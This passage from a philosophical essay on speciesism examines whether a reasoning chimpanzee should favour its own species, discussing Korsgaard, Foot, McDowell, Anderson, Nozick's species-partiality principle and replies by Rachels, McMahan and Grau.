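2. Anyone who says that humans are more important than other animals must therefore say to whom.
3. Humans may be more important to themselves, as my friends are to me. That justifies at most a limited partiality, and it doesn't show that my friends are worth more than other people.
4. For humans to be more important absolutely, they would have to be more important from every point of view, including the points of view of the other animals.
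5. It is hard to believe that, from a chimpanzee's own point of view, human good matters more than the chimpanzee's.
6. So the claim that humans are simply more important makes almost no sense.

Species-absolutism holds that humans matter more from every point of view, so its defenders have to explain why even a chimpanzee should put human good first. Korsgaard can imagine only one kind of explanation, that human good is the purpose towards which everything in the world somehow strives, and she thinks this belongs to an outdated religious picture. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski asked her whether it would help if humans were more important to God. Korsgaard replied that this would not make humans more important absolutely without some further theory connecting God with absolute value.

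An absolutist could instead reject the premise that all value is value for someone. In 1903 G. E. Moore imagined a beautiful world and an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and judged it better that the beautiful one exist. If he was right, some value is not value for anyone, and human lives might have more of it than chimpanzee lives do. Korsgaard calls this way of thinking "the metaethics of human domination", which suggests why people believe in such value but does not prove that there is none.

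Korsgaard supports her own view by explaining how things came to matter. A whetstone is good for a knife because it keeps the knife sharp, but a knife has no point of view from which sharpness is welcome. An animal stays alive by perceiving some things as attractive and others as threatening, and it pursues what it needs as an end. On her account, things first mattered when there were animals to whom they could matter. Someone who shares Moore's intuition could accept this and still believe in untethered value. But they would have to explain why human lives have more of it, and Moore's empty worlds don't help them do that.

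### From one's own good to everyone's

*Fellow Creatures*, a review with the same title as the book, illustrates tethering with squirrels: humans matter to humans, squirrels matter to squirrels, "and that's it". A reasoning squirrel might conclude that humans are none of its business. Korsgaard does not accept this conclusion, because she distinguishes tethered value from relative value. If value were relative, things could be important to me or to you, but nothing would be important absolutely. If value is tethered, my relief from pain matters only because it is good for me, but everyone who can think about value may still have to agree that it is worth bringing about.

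To show that they must agree, Korsgaard adapts an argument from Kant, who held that the moral law binds all rational beings. When a rational agent pursues something because it is good for her, she treats it as good in a way that gives others a reason to respect her pursuit. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard argues that an agent who values things simply because she is interested in them shows that she values herself as an end, someone whose good is worth pursuing for its own sake.

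*Précis of Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) distinguishes an active and a passive side of this idea. On the active side, the agent sees herself as entitled to make laws for herself and others through her choices, which only a rational being can do. On the passive side, she sees herself as a creature whose good is absolutely valuable. Her only ground for this is that things can be good or bad for her, which is equally true of other animals, so she must treat their good as absolutely valuable too. Sebo's (2019) review of *Fellow Creatures* summarises the result as the claim that valuing oneself commits one to valuing all animals as ends.

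Kant instead concluded that animals have no claims under moral laws, because rational beings make those laws together and animals can't take part. Korsgaard replies that a law can protect a being that didn't help to make it. On her view, humans are still special because they can recognise obligations that other animals can't, but they are not "the universe's darlings", a phrase that Metapsychology's *Fellow Creatures* quotes from the book.

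Suppose the reasoning chimpanzee has a toothache and considers relief worth having. If it later learned that it was really a bonobo, the tooth would hurt just as much and relief would be just as worthwhile. Its reason for wanting relief was its pain, not its species. If Korsgaard's argument works, the chimpanzee has to accept the same reason when a human has the toothache.

The weakest step is from "I have a reason to relieve my pain" to "everyone has a reason to relieve my pain". Two chess players each have a reason to win, and neither thinks the opponent ought to help. A chimpanzee might likewise think its toothache gives a reason only to itself, which would make the reason agent-relative. Korsgaard's observation that the chimpanzee values itself doesn't obviously rule this out, since it could value itself without asking anyone else to value it.

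This objection is serious, but it doesn't support species-relativism. If a chimpanzee's pain gives a reason only to that chimpanzee, the result is egoism, and the chimpanzee has no more reason to help another chimpanzee than to help a human. Things matter to individuals, and Korsgaard believes that even what is good for a group depends on what is good for individual creatures. She warns against confusing the good of a species with the good of its members. For example, a species may adapt better to changing conditions if its members grow old and die, making way for new and slightly different ones, but that doesn't make growing old good for any of them.

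### Comparing a human's loss with a dog's

If everything good must be good for someone, it is hard to say which of two outcomes is better when they benefit different creatures. Suppose the dose would give the chimpanzee one hour of relief or the human ten. Neither outcome would be better for both of them. Korsgaard accepts that her view "blocks aggregation", meaning that goods belonging to different creatures do not add up to a larger good. She also accepts that it permits changes in the name of the good only if nobody loses by them. She acknowledges that some people find this hard to accept. That is understandable, since most of us think ten hours of relief is better than one, whoever gets it.

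Korsgaard's critics also point to emergencies. Nearly everyone would save a human rather than a dog, which seems to show that we think humans matter more. Korsgaard's alternative explanation is that the human may lose more by dying than the dog would. This explanation depends on the idea that an animal can have more or less of a self.

She uses "self" to mean a point of view that has some unity, both at a time and over time. In humans, memory of particular events contributes to this unity, but an animal can have a lasting point of view without such memories. A dog that people often beat becomes fearful or aggressive, and it then experiences each new person differently. An animal that makes a friend, or builds a burrow and returns to it every evening, is also connecting its experiences. The more an animal does this, the more sense it makes to say it has a good or bad life as well as good or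 bad moments. An animal with little continuing self may have less to lose by dying. Its death would then matter less because it mattered less to the animal, but that would not make the animal itself less important.

Korsgaard is less sure about pain. In a footnote, she says she is ambivalent even about the conclusion that what matters to a creature depends on how unified its self is. Animals may suffer less than we do because they do not brood on their suffering, or more because they don't know it will soon be over. She also points out that humans, unlike animals, can laugh at their pains. So there is no general reason to treat a human's pain before a dog's when the two are equally intense.

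A rescuer who denies that goods add up across creatures can still consistently judge that the human would lose more than the dog would, because comparing two losses doesn't require adding them. Korsgaard suggests that if value for a creature can become absolute value, this comparison might give us a reason to save the human. Her view therefore leaves some room for weighing one loss against another, but much less for weighing one human death against the deaths of fifty dogs, since she denies that the fifty dogs' losses add up.

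If a human stranger would lose more by dying than a chimpanzee stranger would, a reasoning chimpanzee has the same reason to save the human as we do. Neither rescuer has that reason if the chimpanzee stranger's life is as rich and continuous as the human's. Because this reason doesn't depend on the rescuer's species, it can't support species-relativism. It also can't support the view that humans come first just for being human, because it depends on the selves of the two strangers.

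### The wolf that does not hunt

The British philosopher Philippa Foot gives species a larger role in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argues that we judge living things by the standards of their own kind of life. She draws on the American philosopher Michael Thompson's work on the logic of statements such as "human beings have thirty-two teeth". This statement describes the human form of life, and people who have lost teeth fall short of that description without refuting it. "Wolves hunt in packs" is a statement of the same kind. If a certain wolf doesn't hunt with its pack, it follows that something is wrong with it as a wolf.

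Levy (2009) explains that Foot counts a wolf as defective if it shares in the meat but takes no part in the hunt, and a honeybee as defective if it finds nectar but doesn't perform the dance that directs other bees to it. The wolf may be the best-fed animal in the pack, so a natural defect need not harm the animal that has it. Single cases also don't settle what counts as a defect, so a slow deer is defective even on a day when a swift one runs into a trap.

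Foot did not say precisely what living well means for a more complex animal. Rosalind Hursthouse, a New Zealand philosopher who developed the approach, proposed four ends by which to judge a social animal. *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* (Hendley, 2009) lists them as the individual's survival, the continuance of its species, its characteristic pleasures and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its social group.

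Foot judges the human will in the same way as eyesight or hearing. On her view, someone who sees no reason to keep promises has defective practical reasoning, much as someone who cannot hear speech has defective hearing. By the same standard, willingness to work for the pack looks like a virtue in a reasoning wolf, and one that saw no reason to join the hunt would have a defective will.

But this would be loyalty to a pack rather than to wolves in general. The standards by which we judge a wolf come from its species, but meeting them need not benefit the species. A mother bear that abandons her cubs is defective as a bear because bears raise their young, but the ones she has failed are her cubs. The cleaner fish is a clearer example, since a good one serves fish of other species. A dog devoted to a human family may likewise be an excellent dog.

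Natural goodness has an uglier result when applied to chimpanzees, because killing neighbours seems to have helped the Ngogo community raise more young. Hursthouse's list includes both the continuance of the species and the success of the group. If these ends determine what counts as a virtue in a chimpanzee, a reasoning chimpanzee that refuses to join a raid might be as defective as the idle wolf.

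The philosopher Scott Woodcock raises a dilemma for Foot's account of human beings. Either her standards are natural, and morally objectionable things will sometimes count as good, or she relies on a standard that does not come from nature. Jordan, who defends Foot, accepts that her account includes a standard that does not rest on what is typical of a species, and denies that this is a problem. Jordan may well be right about humans, but such a standard means that we can't learn what a reasoning chimpanzee ought to do by recording what chimpanzees typically do.

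### McDowell's rational wolf

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), John McDowell imagines a pack of wolves that suddenly acquire reason. According to Whyman's *Dialectical Aristotelianism*, each wolf can now step back from its impulses and ask, "Why should I do this?" It still has a wolf's stomach and appetite, but it can wonder whether to give up meat.

Telling the wolf that wolves hunt in packs is not enough either. On McDowell's view, that fact alone gives a rational wolf no reason to hunt with the pack. It might have a reason if hunting together is the most reliable way for wolves to get what they need. But an idle wolf can accept this and point out that it gets what it needs by letting the others do the work, so it may not need to hunt with them, even if wolves in general do.

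McDowell's wolf still reasons as an animal with a body. He borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared thinkers to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The wolf can examine any of its habits and values, but it has to rely on the others while it does so. Its nature limits which ways of living it can sensibly consider, but no longer settles how it should live.

McDowell's essay came out six years before *Natural Goodness*, so he was responding to an earlier statement of Foot's position. Some of her admirers think they hardly disagree. Settegast (2019), reviewing *John Hacker-Wright (ed.): Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, reports that Hursthouse reads McDowell as helpfully explaining Foot's view. Hendley thinks McDowell's objections clarify what is worth keeping in it and do not refute it.

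Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, give a more direct reply. Suppose someone helped you to get a job. Her help is your reason to thank her, and if that reason is conclusive, it is enough to settle that you should. If a philosopher asks why past help is a reason for gratitude, Foot's answer would refer to how human beings live. That answer explains why the help is a reason, but it need not be one of your own reasons, so you can thank her without thinking about the human form of life.

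Likewise, a wolf's reason to hunt might be that the other wolves can't bring down an elk without it. The way wolves live explains why this is a reason, but nobody has to persuade the wolf to want to be a good specimen of its species. If the wolf demanded a further reason for acting on each reason, it would never finish. Hlobil and Nieswandt compare the wolf to a mathematician, who can make a sound inference without being able to prove that inferences of that form are valid.

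Their reply answers the question "Why should I care about being a good wolf?", because Foot never said that the wolf should. But it creates a new problem when reasoners of two species meet. If human nature determines what is a reason for humans, chimpanzee nature presumably determines what is a reason for chimpanzees. A human's pain might then be a reason for other humans to help but no reason at all for a chimpanzee, even one that reasons perfectly by the standards of its kind. This would be a deeper relativism than a rule that everyone should favour their own species, because the chimpanzee would not even have a reason to help that it was setting aside.

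Foot's theory allows for this possibility but does not show that chimpanzees are really like that. Hlobil and Nieswandt accept that we cannot pick out flourishing humans to study without already knowing something about good practical reasoning. The problem is worse with chimpanzees, because none of them reason about what to do in the way we have imagined, so there is no flourishing reasoner to observe. Records of grooming and killing describe animals that cannot ask why they should do what they do. The claim that a sound chimpanzee reasoner would ignore a human in pain is therefore a guess, and the theory gives the opposite guess as much support.

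Foot's followers also disagree about how far justice extends. Settegast reports that Matthias Haase, disagreeing with Thompson, suggests that relations of justice may hold between members of different rational species. A human would then have some claim on a reasoning chimpanzee. Settegast wonders whether this gives up species as the basis of ethics and moves towards Kant, since the claim would rest on being rational rather than on belonging to a certain species.

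Much of the natural goodness account still holds. How a species lives affects what its members need and which relationships matter to them, and it may explain why a reasoning wolf has reasons to help its pack. But McDowell is right that the wolf can't decide what to do by observing what wolves do. Even if wolf nature determines all of the wolf's reasons, those might not include a reason to help another wolf just because it is a wolf.

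### Could members of one species be superior to members of another?

Korsgaard thinks there is no point of view from which to rank creatures. Foot has a standard for each species but none for deciding whether a good wolf is better than a good deer. Anderson (1993), in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, proposes a ranking anyway. He asks, as a reasoning chimpanzee could, whether any living thing can be superior to one of a different species, and what that would mean. He asks this instead of whether humans are superior so that the answer will not favour humans merely for being human and will also apply to a wolf and an oak tree.

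He finds several things that superiority might mean:

- Members of one species have more inherent worth than members of another.
- When like interests conflict, we ought to prefer those of one species.
- Members of one species have more kinds of good open to them.

The American philosopher Paul Taylor argued that all living things have equal inherent worth, whatever their species. Louis Lombardi replied that humans have more worth because they have a wider range of capacities. Taylor asked in reply why a wider range should mean greater worth, and whether reasoning is a better capacity than seeing a mouse from two hundred yards away. Anderson says that seeing the mouse is more important to an eagle.

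Singer rejects preferring one species when like interests conflict, which he calls speciesism. Anderson examines a compromise by Donald VanDeVeer, who would sometimes sacrifice a creature's interests to those of another creature that has psychological capacities the first lacks. Anderson objects that VanDeVeer does not explain why those capacities should decide the matter. He also objects that VanDeVeer's principles would let someone with a serious interest in learning cut down the oldest elm he can find just to learn how long elms live.

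Anderson himself prefers to count kinds of good, and he takes his list from Aristotle. All living things can have life and health. Animals can also have perception, satisfied desires and bodily pleasure. Some creatures can have further goods, such as knowledge, aesthetic achievement and moral virtue. John Stuart Mill said that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. Anderson explains this by saying that Socrates, whom he calls the "Swine-Plus", has everything open to a pig and more.

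Counting goods is difficult. Anderson does not want to call a flying fish superior to a herring just because it can do something a herring can't. He replies that only some capacities give rise to a good, but largely leaves open which ones do. Korsgaard also asks who would be better off. She holds that music and science are not good for an animal that can't appreciate them, so its life is no worse without them. When Mill says that it is better to be Socrates, he seems to imagine someone choosing between two lives, but a pig cannot choose the life of Socrates.

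Even if the count is sound, Anderson argues that little follows from it. It might be better to be a healthy pig than Socrates in such agony that he could no longer think. More importantly, human superiority to prairie dogs does not entail that human interests come first. Pain is the same sort of thing in a cat as in a person, and Anderson thinks that like interests deserve the same moral weight. The absolutist needs another premise to get from "this patient has more kinds of good in his life" to "this patient should have the painkiller", and Anderson sees no sign of a good argument for one.

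The premise that having more kinds of good gives a species priority could also count against humans. Suppose visitors from another planet had all our kinds of good and others that we can't even understand. A human doctor with a single dose of painkiller would then have to treat a visitor's headache and leave a human child with an equally bad one in pain. Most people who think that humans come first would refuse to do this, which suggests that their view doesn't rest on the number of goods in a life.

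### The two doses

In the case of the two strangers, both patients are in equal pain and relief would be good for either. On Korsgaard's view, the chimpanzee has to treat both goods as worth pursuing and has no ground for ranking one patient above the other, so a lottery would be fair. Singer could also recommend a lottery, because he thinks the two outcomes are equally good. Korsgaard can't give that reason, since she denies that either outcome is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. If the human would get ten hours of relief and the chimpanzee one, Singer would favour treating the human. Korsgaard could say at most that the ten hours matter more to the human than the one hour does to the chimpanzee, and hope that this comparison is enough to decide the case.

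It is unclear what natural goodness implies about the strangers. Chimpanzees live by cooperating within their own community, and the sick chimpanzee is from outside it. The chimpanzee holding the dose might have a reason to help anyone in pain, or only those it lives with, depending on what counts as sound reasoning for a chimpanzee. Either way, the patient's species would not be the reason to help.

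The reasoning dog is in a different position because one of its patients is the human it lives with. Korsgaard allows some partiality towards those who are important to us, and a follower of Foot could add that living with people is part of how dogs live. The dog might still ask, as McDowell's wolf does, why it should do what dogs do. But its years with this person could give it a reason to treat him even if no other dog had ever lived with a human.

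## The principle that every species may favour its own

A reasoning chimpanzee could stop looking for a theory of value that favours chimpanzees and claim instead that it is permitted to favour them. Parents may put their own children first, so perhaps the members of any species may put one another first. The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick suggested this in "About Mammals and People", his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* in the *New York Times Book Review*. Regan argued that many animals have rights that forbid us to farm them or experiment on them. Nozick's suggestion is only a few lines long, and he did not think he had proved it. He reprinted the review in *Socratic Puzzles* (1997).

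### The argument from species overlap

Nozick was answering an argument that compares animals with certain human beings. People often say that humans have rights and animals do not because humans can reason, talk or tell right from wrong. But newborn babies can do none of these things, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. We could require less, such as the ability to feel pain and want things, but many animals have that too. So anyone who thinks these humans have rights because of their own characteristics must say the same of animals with similar minds.

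Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, a name that Jan Narveson, a libertarian critic of animal rights, gave it in 1977. Milburn (2018), in *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan*, prefers "the argument from species overlap", which describes nobody as marginal.

One way to resist the argument is to appeal to what human beings are normally like. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal experiments, held that disabled people who cannot reason morally still belong to the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind". McMahan replies by imagining that all human beings are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God creates one woman, who has never heard of Jesus, without that sin. If people deserve whatever suits the normal members of their kind, she deserves hell too. McMahan suspects that most people would expect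 a just God to consider whether she was actually sinful.

Nozick suggested that simply being human may command special respect "only from other humans". This would follow from a general principle that "members of any species may legitimately give their fellows" more weight than an impartial observer would. He added that if lions were moral agents, they could not be criticised for putting other lions first.

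This form of species-relativism permits a human to put a baby before a dog, even if the two have equally simple minds. The reason would be the baby's relation to the human, so it would not apply to a lion. The view also fitted another of Nozick's worries, that people who accepted the comparison between animals and disabled humans would come to care less about the humans rather than more about the animals.

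### Symmetry and special pleading

We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Agents may sometimes give individuals extra weight because of how they are related to them.
2. Belonging to the same species is one of the relations that permit this.
3. Whatever this relation permits, it permits to moral agents of every species.
4. So human beings may give extra weight to other human beings.

Few people reject the first step, since nearly everyone allows parents some favouritism. The third step reflects what the English philosopher R. M. Hare called universalizability, the weak form of impartiality from section 1. Someone who thinks he may jump the queue at a clinic must give a reason other than who he is, such as a bleeding hand, and must then let other people with bleeding hands jump the queue too.

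Nozick avoids the charge of special pleading because he holds that lions may put lions first, just as humans may put humans first. A human who claimed this permission only for humans, without giving a reason for the difference, would be guilty of special pleading.

We give up little by making this concession, however, because no lion can make use of it. Symmetry is also easy to achieve. "Everyone may favour people born in the same month as themselves" treats all twelve months alike, but nobody thinks a shared birth month is a reason to give someone the last painkiller. We can put any relation into this form, so the form doesn't show which relations matter. The second step therefore needs separate support.

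Nozick admitted that he had no theory of why species membership matters, but he thought that little followed from this because hardly anyone had tried to construct one. In 2014 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage Milburn quotes, they say that the failure to find a convincing reason "strongly suggests that there is no such reason". *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* lists 25 philosophers who defend speciesism or hold views that imply it. Their failure to convince Singer doesn't show that all of them are wrong, but it is no longer true that hardly anyone has tried.

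### Rachels's reply

James Rachels, who answered Nozick in *Created from Animals* (1990), distinguished unqualified from qualified speciesism. An unqualified speciesist thinks that an individual's species by itself affects how we should treat it. A qualified speciesist thinks that species matters only because it goes along with something else, such as the ability to reason.

Rachels objected to qualified speciesism on the ground that whether a difference is relevant depends on the treatment in question. Engel illustrates this with city planning, a job for which we have good reason to prefer a candidate who can reason. But the ability to reason is irrelevant to whether we may drip bleach into someone's eyes. Doing this to a human is wrong because it causes severe pain and blindness, and it does the same to a rabbit.

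Nozick's principle depends on the unqualified kind of speciesism. If humans came first because they can reason, a lion that was a moral agent would have to take this into account, and we could criticise it for putting other lions first. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *The Origin of Speciesism*, make a similar point about defenders of animal experiments, many of whom had adopted Cohen's declaration "I am a speciesist". They observe that appeals to species loyalty are out of place unless the difference of species is supposed to matter in itself. A researcher who thinks human interests count for more because humans are cleverer does not need to appeal to loyalty.

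Rachels argued against unqualified speciesism by comparing species with race. We belong to groups larger than a family and smaller than a species, and race is one of them. If we put "race" where Nozick wrote "species", we get a principle that lets people of every race count one another's interests for more than those of outsiders. This principle is just as symmetrical, since it permits black people exactly what it permits white people, yet we rightly reject it. The comparison shows that anyone who accepts Nozick's principle has to identify a difference between species and race, though it doesn't prove that species is irrelevant.

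McMahan doubts that belonging to the same species is a relation that justifies partiality. He accepts that some relations matter in themselves, such as that between parent and child. But being fellow members of the animal kingdom seems not to matter at all, and most liberals think race is a pernicious ground for loyalty. Sharing a species is a matter of ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, which makes it look like race. It is not a close or personal relation, and it doesn't consist in shared values, because the most severely disabled human beings can't share our values. McMahan's earlier book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) allowed that this relation might count for something. But in a passage quoted in Grau's *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (2015), he gave it "only minimal moral significance", and no more than race has.

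*Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* argues that an appeal to ancestry would support a different principle from one about species. Ancestry may look like a more promising basis for favouring our own species, since it also connects the members of a family. All living humans share a more recent ancestor with one another than with any animal, and on one estimate even the most distantly related humans are fiftieth cousins. But ancestry comes in degrees, so if closer relatives had stronger claims on us, we would have more reason to help some humans than others, and more reason to help a chimpanzee than a parrot. A principle about species gives us the same reason to help every human and no reason to help either animal. The principle about ancestry would also tend to favour people of one's own ethnic background, which defenders of species loyalty want to avoid.

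Family members share more than ancestry. Parents usually live with their children and have taken on responsibility for them, and the children may later owe their parents something in return. These facts might fully explain why family members should favour one another, and none of them holds between strangers of the same species.

### Ned the Neanderthal

Section 1 described Bernstein's case of Ned, a friend who turns out to have grown from recovered Neanderthal DNA. The case is also a problem for Nozick once we remove the friendship, which would be a reason to help Ned whatever his species.

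Suppose you meet two strangers, Ned and another man, in a hospital waiting room. Their headaches are equally bad, and you have one aspirin. You are about to draw lots when a nurse shows you a DNA test revealing that Ned is not human. According to Nozick's principle, you may now give the aspirin to the other man without drawing lots. It is hard to see why the test result should make this difference.

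Ned may put other Neanderthals first, just as everyone else may put their own species first, but there are no other Neanderthals. Nobody can favour him for being of their species, while billions of people may put one another ahead of him for that reason. Everyone has the same permission, but how much it benefits someone depends on how many members their species has and how much those members can do for them.

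A defender of the principle could reply that Ned is human, whatever his DNA. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, expects speciesists to give a similar reply about two cases devised by the philosopher Travis Timmerman. Anomaly is born to human parents and looks like any other baby, but has a mutation that prevents her from having children with a human. Irene has human DNA, but a scientist has made her look exactly like a dog. Both have the mental capacities of a dog. Anomaly isn't human if genes determine species, and Irene isn't if observable traits do. Jaquet thinks most speciesists would insist that both are human and conclude that neither biological definition captures what people ordinarily mean by the word.

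He may well be right about what speciesists would say. But this reply creates a difficulty for Nozick, whose principle covers lions because they are a species. If being human means something richer than belonging to a certain species, we need to know the equivalent for lions before we can give them the same permission. It is hard to see why the biological idea of a species, which applies to both lions and humans, should matter morally. The ordinary idea of a human being seems to matter more, but it may have no counterpart among lions.

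### How species might differ from race

Racism would be wrong even if races were real biological divisions, so favouring one's own species cannot be defended merely on the ground that species are real divisions and races are not. LaFollette and Shanks mention Louis Agassiz, a nineteenth-century Harvard biologist who believed that the biblical Adam was the ancestor only of white people and that other races had other ancestors. He was wrong, but even if he had been right, a doctor would not have been justified in giving a white patient the last painkiller because the patient was white.

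Grau suggests a better answer, which is that "human being" was never a purely biological idea. He follows Bernard Williams in pointing out that we speak of human rights and of humanism. Someone who argues against a nationalist by saying that we are all human beings is appealing to something they expect the nationalist to care about already, not to facts about who can interbreed with whom.

People have mostly used ideas of race to exclude others, while they have often used the idea of humanity to include them. This difference helps to explain why loyalty to humanity can feel like the opposite of racism. But appealing to humanity includes everyone only when everyone concerned is human. If the other patient is a chimpanzee, "we are all human beings" is a reason to exclude the chimpanzee.

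Grau also defends the idea that an individual's kind can matter even if the individual lacks what is typical of the kind. He thinks a child whose mind will never develop beyond a dog's has suffered a terrible misfortune, while a healthy dog has not. McMahan thinks we should measure both against what their own natures make possible, in which case the child may not be unfortunate at all. Grau finds this hard to accept, as most people would. If he is right, species affects how we judge a life, but it doesn't follow that members of a species may favour one another. Grau himself says that how deprived someone is and what moral status they have are separate questions. A reasoning chimpanzee could also see that the child had been unlucky, and if that is a reason to help the child, it is a reason for chimpanzees as well as humans.

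Other defenders dispute the charge of prejudice. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that racists accept claims about intelligence or character on evidence they would reject elsewhere. A speciesist may find it intuitive that humans count for more. If she also relies on intuition in other moral questions, she is not using a double standard.

*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reports that many philosophers find Kagan's argument unsatisfactory and offers a different one. The paper treats a belief as prejudiced if it is irrational, dismissive of the evidence and held with bad intentions. Well-informed and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, and if you regard an opponent as your equal in all these respects, you can't consistently accuse her of prejudice.

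These arguments may clear speciesists of bigotry, but they do not show that speciesism is right, and the second argument's author says so. Kagan's test would also clear an unusual racist who had no false beliefs about intelligence and simply found it intuitive that his own race counted for more, but that would not make his view any more plausible.

The Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* is similarly cautious. It argues that being human might be enough for moral consideration even if it isn't necessary, so insects could count too. It also suggests that species could justify treating a human and a Vulcan, a highly logical alien from *Star Trek*, differently even if they were alike in everything else. But Ned is in much the same position as the Vulcan, and in his case the suggestion seems wrong.

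### Human and animal backgrounds

In his review, Nozick gives another argument for treating a severely disabled human better than an animal with a similar mind. He thought that we see even such a human against the background of human history, civilisation and family life, and that we see animals against a different background. The total difference between these "two rich tapestries", one richer than the other, may be what matters, rather than any difference between the two individuals.

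This view has some merit. A list of mental capacities leaves out the family that has been waiting for a newborn baby and the language she will soon begin to learn. It also leaves out the fact that a disabled child who never learns to speak is still someone's daughter and perhaps someone's sister.

But as Milburn points out, Nozick is describing how we see humans and animals, which doesn't establish how we ought to treat them. Slave owners also saw their slaves against a different background from their own. Nozick himself worried that "scoundrels too may seek refuge" in the claim that some differences are too large and complicated to state. He concluded only that until philosophers can assess these backgrounds morally, nobody will take their more startling conclusions seriously. This prediction about readers could be true even if those conclusions were correct.

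The argument also fits badly with his principle about species. If humans come first because their background is richer, a lion that was a moral agent ought to recognise this and put humans first. If what matters is instead a shared background with the individual, a pet dog shares much of ours, and the reasoning dog has more reason to treat its human than to treat the strange dog.

### How much weight, and for what

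Nozick says that we may give members of our own species more weight, but not how much more. In section 1, *w* stood for the weight an agent gives to relief for its own species when relief for anyone else counts as 1. If *w* is 1.1, an hour of relief for a human takes priority over an hour for a lion in equal pain, but not over two hours. If *w* is 1,000, one minute for the human takes priority over sixteen hours for the lion. Someone who accepts a weight of 1.1 could still be horrified by a weight of 1,000.

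Nozick's other writings suggest that he had nothing like the second in mind. In *Constraints and Animals*, part of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that snapping your fingers to music would somehow kill 10,000 contented cows, and he thinks it would be wrong to snap them. He also concluded that what Americans gain from eating animals does not justify eating them. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, notes that Nozick was a vegetarian and that, in the 1983 review itself, Nozick grants animals some inherent value, though less than people have. Grau also says that his own kind of speciesism does not justify most of the harm that humans do to animals.

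How we may use the extra weight matters as much as its size. A mother may pay for her own son's operation rather than a stranger's, but she may not steal a stranger's kidney for him. Gerald Paske, quoted in *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism*, likewise thinks we may favour members of what he calls the human family as long as we don't violate anyone else's rights. McMahan also thinks that a special relation can be a reason for extra generosity, but that our basic reasons not to kill or harm someone depend on what that individual is like. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, disagrees with him about killing and argues that there are more plausible ways for species to be relevant than McMahan allows.

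Nozick's word "weight" could cover helping alone or harming as well, and each reading is a problem for him. If the principle covers only helping, it doesn't answer Regan, whose main complaint was about farms, hunters and laboratories. Regan could accept that a human may give the last painkiller to another human and still say that nobody may lock up a chimpanzee to test the drug. If the principle also covers harming, it goes far beyond what we allow parents to do for their children. The family example, which made the first step of the argument easy to accept, therefore doesn't support this stronger version.

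### A stronger species

Humans are currently the strongest species on Earth, but the principle would also permit a stronger species to favour its own members over us. Suppose visitors with far better technology arrive during an epidemic that is killing millions of people. They have a drug that would cure us, but they want to keep it for a mild rash of their own. If *w* can be as large as they like, they do nothing wrong by letting us die. If the principle also covers harming, they may infect healthy people to develop a better treatment for the rash.

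A human who had defended animal experiments with Nozick's principle could not say that the visitors were wronging him. He could still try to escape or fight back, because the principle also lets him put humans first, but he would have to accept that both sides were acting within their rights.

He might protest that the visitors ought to respect any being that can reason. This is a much better argument, but it no longer appeals to species. It gives the visitors a reason to respect him even though they are not human, and it would also require us to respect a chimpanzee that could reason. It also leaves out newborn babies, whom the principle was supposed to protect, because they cannot reason yet.

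## When partiality toward a group is justified

Nozick's principle is appealing because it resembles partiality within families. Few people object when a mother buys medicine for her own child first, and it may seem similar for a chimpanzee to favour another chimpanzee. Whether the comparison holds depends on why the mother may favour her child. If the reason is that she has raised him, it doesn't justify favouring strangers of the same species.

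Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, surveys the reasons philosophers have given for partiality. Some are based on the agent's own projects, some on the relationship between the two parties, and some on the value of the individual favoured. Impartialists can also defend partial habits, by arguing that everyone is better off when people have them.

Lange also separates permissions from duties. You may spend an evening playing the drums when you could do more good elsewhere, but you wrong nobody if you give up the drums, whereas a father who stops looking after his daughter wrongs her. Philosophers call what he owes her an associative duty, meaning one that arises from a special relationship. Such duties might require you to risk drowning to save your child but not a stranger, or to help your sister first even if a stranger's need is more urgent. Lange includes membership of the same species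 among the relationships that might create these duties. If it does, the reasoning chimpanzee would wrong the other chimpanzee by giving the dose to the human, which is more than Nozick claimed.

### McMahan's scale

People are partial to their families, friends, compatriots, race and species, but McMahan points out in *The Limits of National Partiality* that these loyalties are not equally defensible. He places national partiality somewhere between partiality toward family, which we both allow and expect, and partiality toward race, which most people condemn. National loyalty can make people generous to compatriots they have never met, but often by stressing how different foreigners are.

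If shared species is a purely biological relation, as McMahan holds, it belongs near the racial end. Members of a nation, by contrast, usually share some mixture of history, territory, language and institutions, and most of the adults have to see themselves as belonging together. A chimpanzee in West Africa and one in Uganda have no such history, and neither knows that the other exists. A reasoning chimpanzee could learn from a zoology book that they belong to the same species, but this would not give them a shared history.

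McMahan warns that no special relation is quite like any other. Nationalists compare the nation to a family and their opponents compare nationalism to racism, and he thinks neither comparison is close. We should be equally careful when we compare species membership to other relations. Its resemblance to race is a good reason to be suspicious of species partiality, but to show that shared species can't justify partiality, we need to know what makes other relations matter.

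### Projects and character

The English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Suppose the man reasons that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams said that this man has "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped the thought of her would be enough.

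Williams believed that certain commitments to people or causes, which he called ground projects, make a person who he is and give his life meaning. If someone had to drop these commitments whenever he could do more good elsewhere, he would have no reason left to care about his life or about morality.

Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, also thinks that we find value first in our own commitments. He imagines Gerard, a football hooligan with no apparent talents, whose ambition is to drink a lot of beer every evening and, on a good night, kick some heads in. Cottingham doubts that an impartial spectator would think Gerard's life mattered as much as a gifted pianist's. If we can see value in Gerard's life, we see it from close up, as his relatives might.

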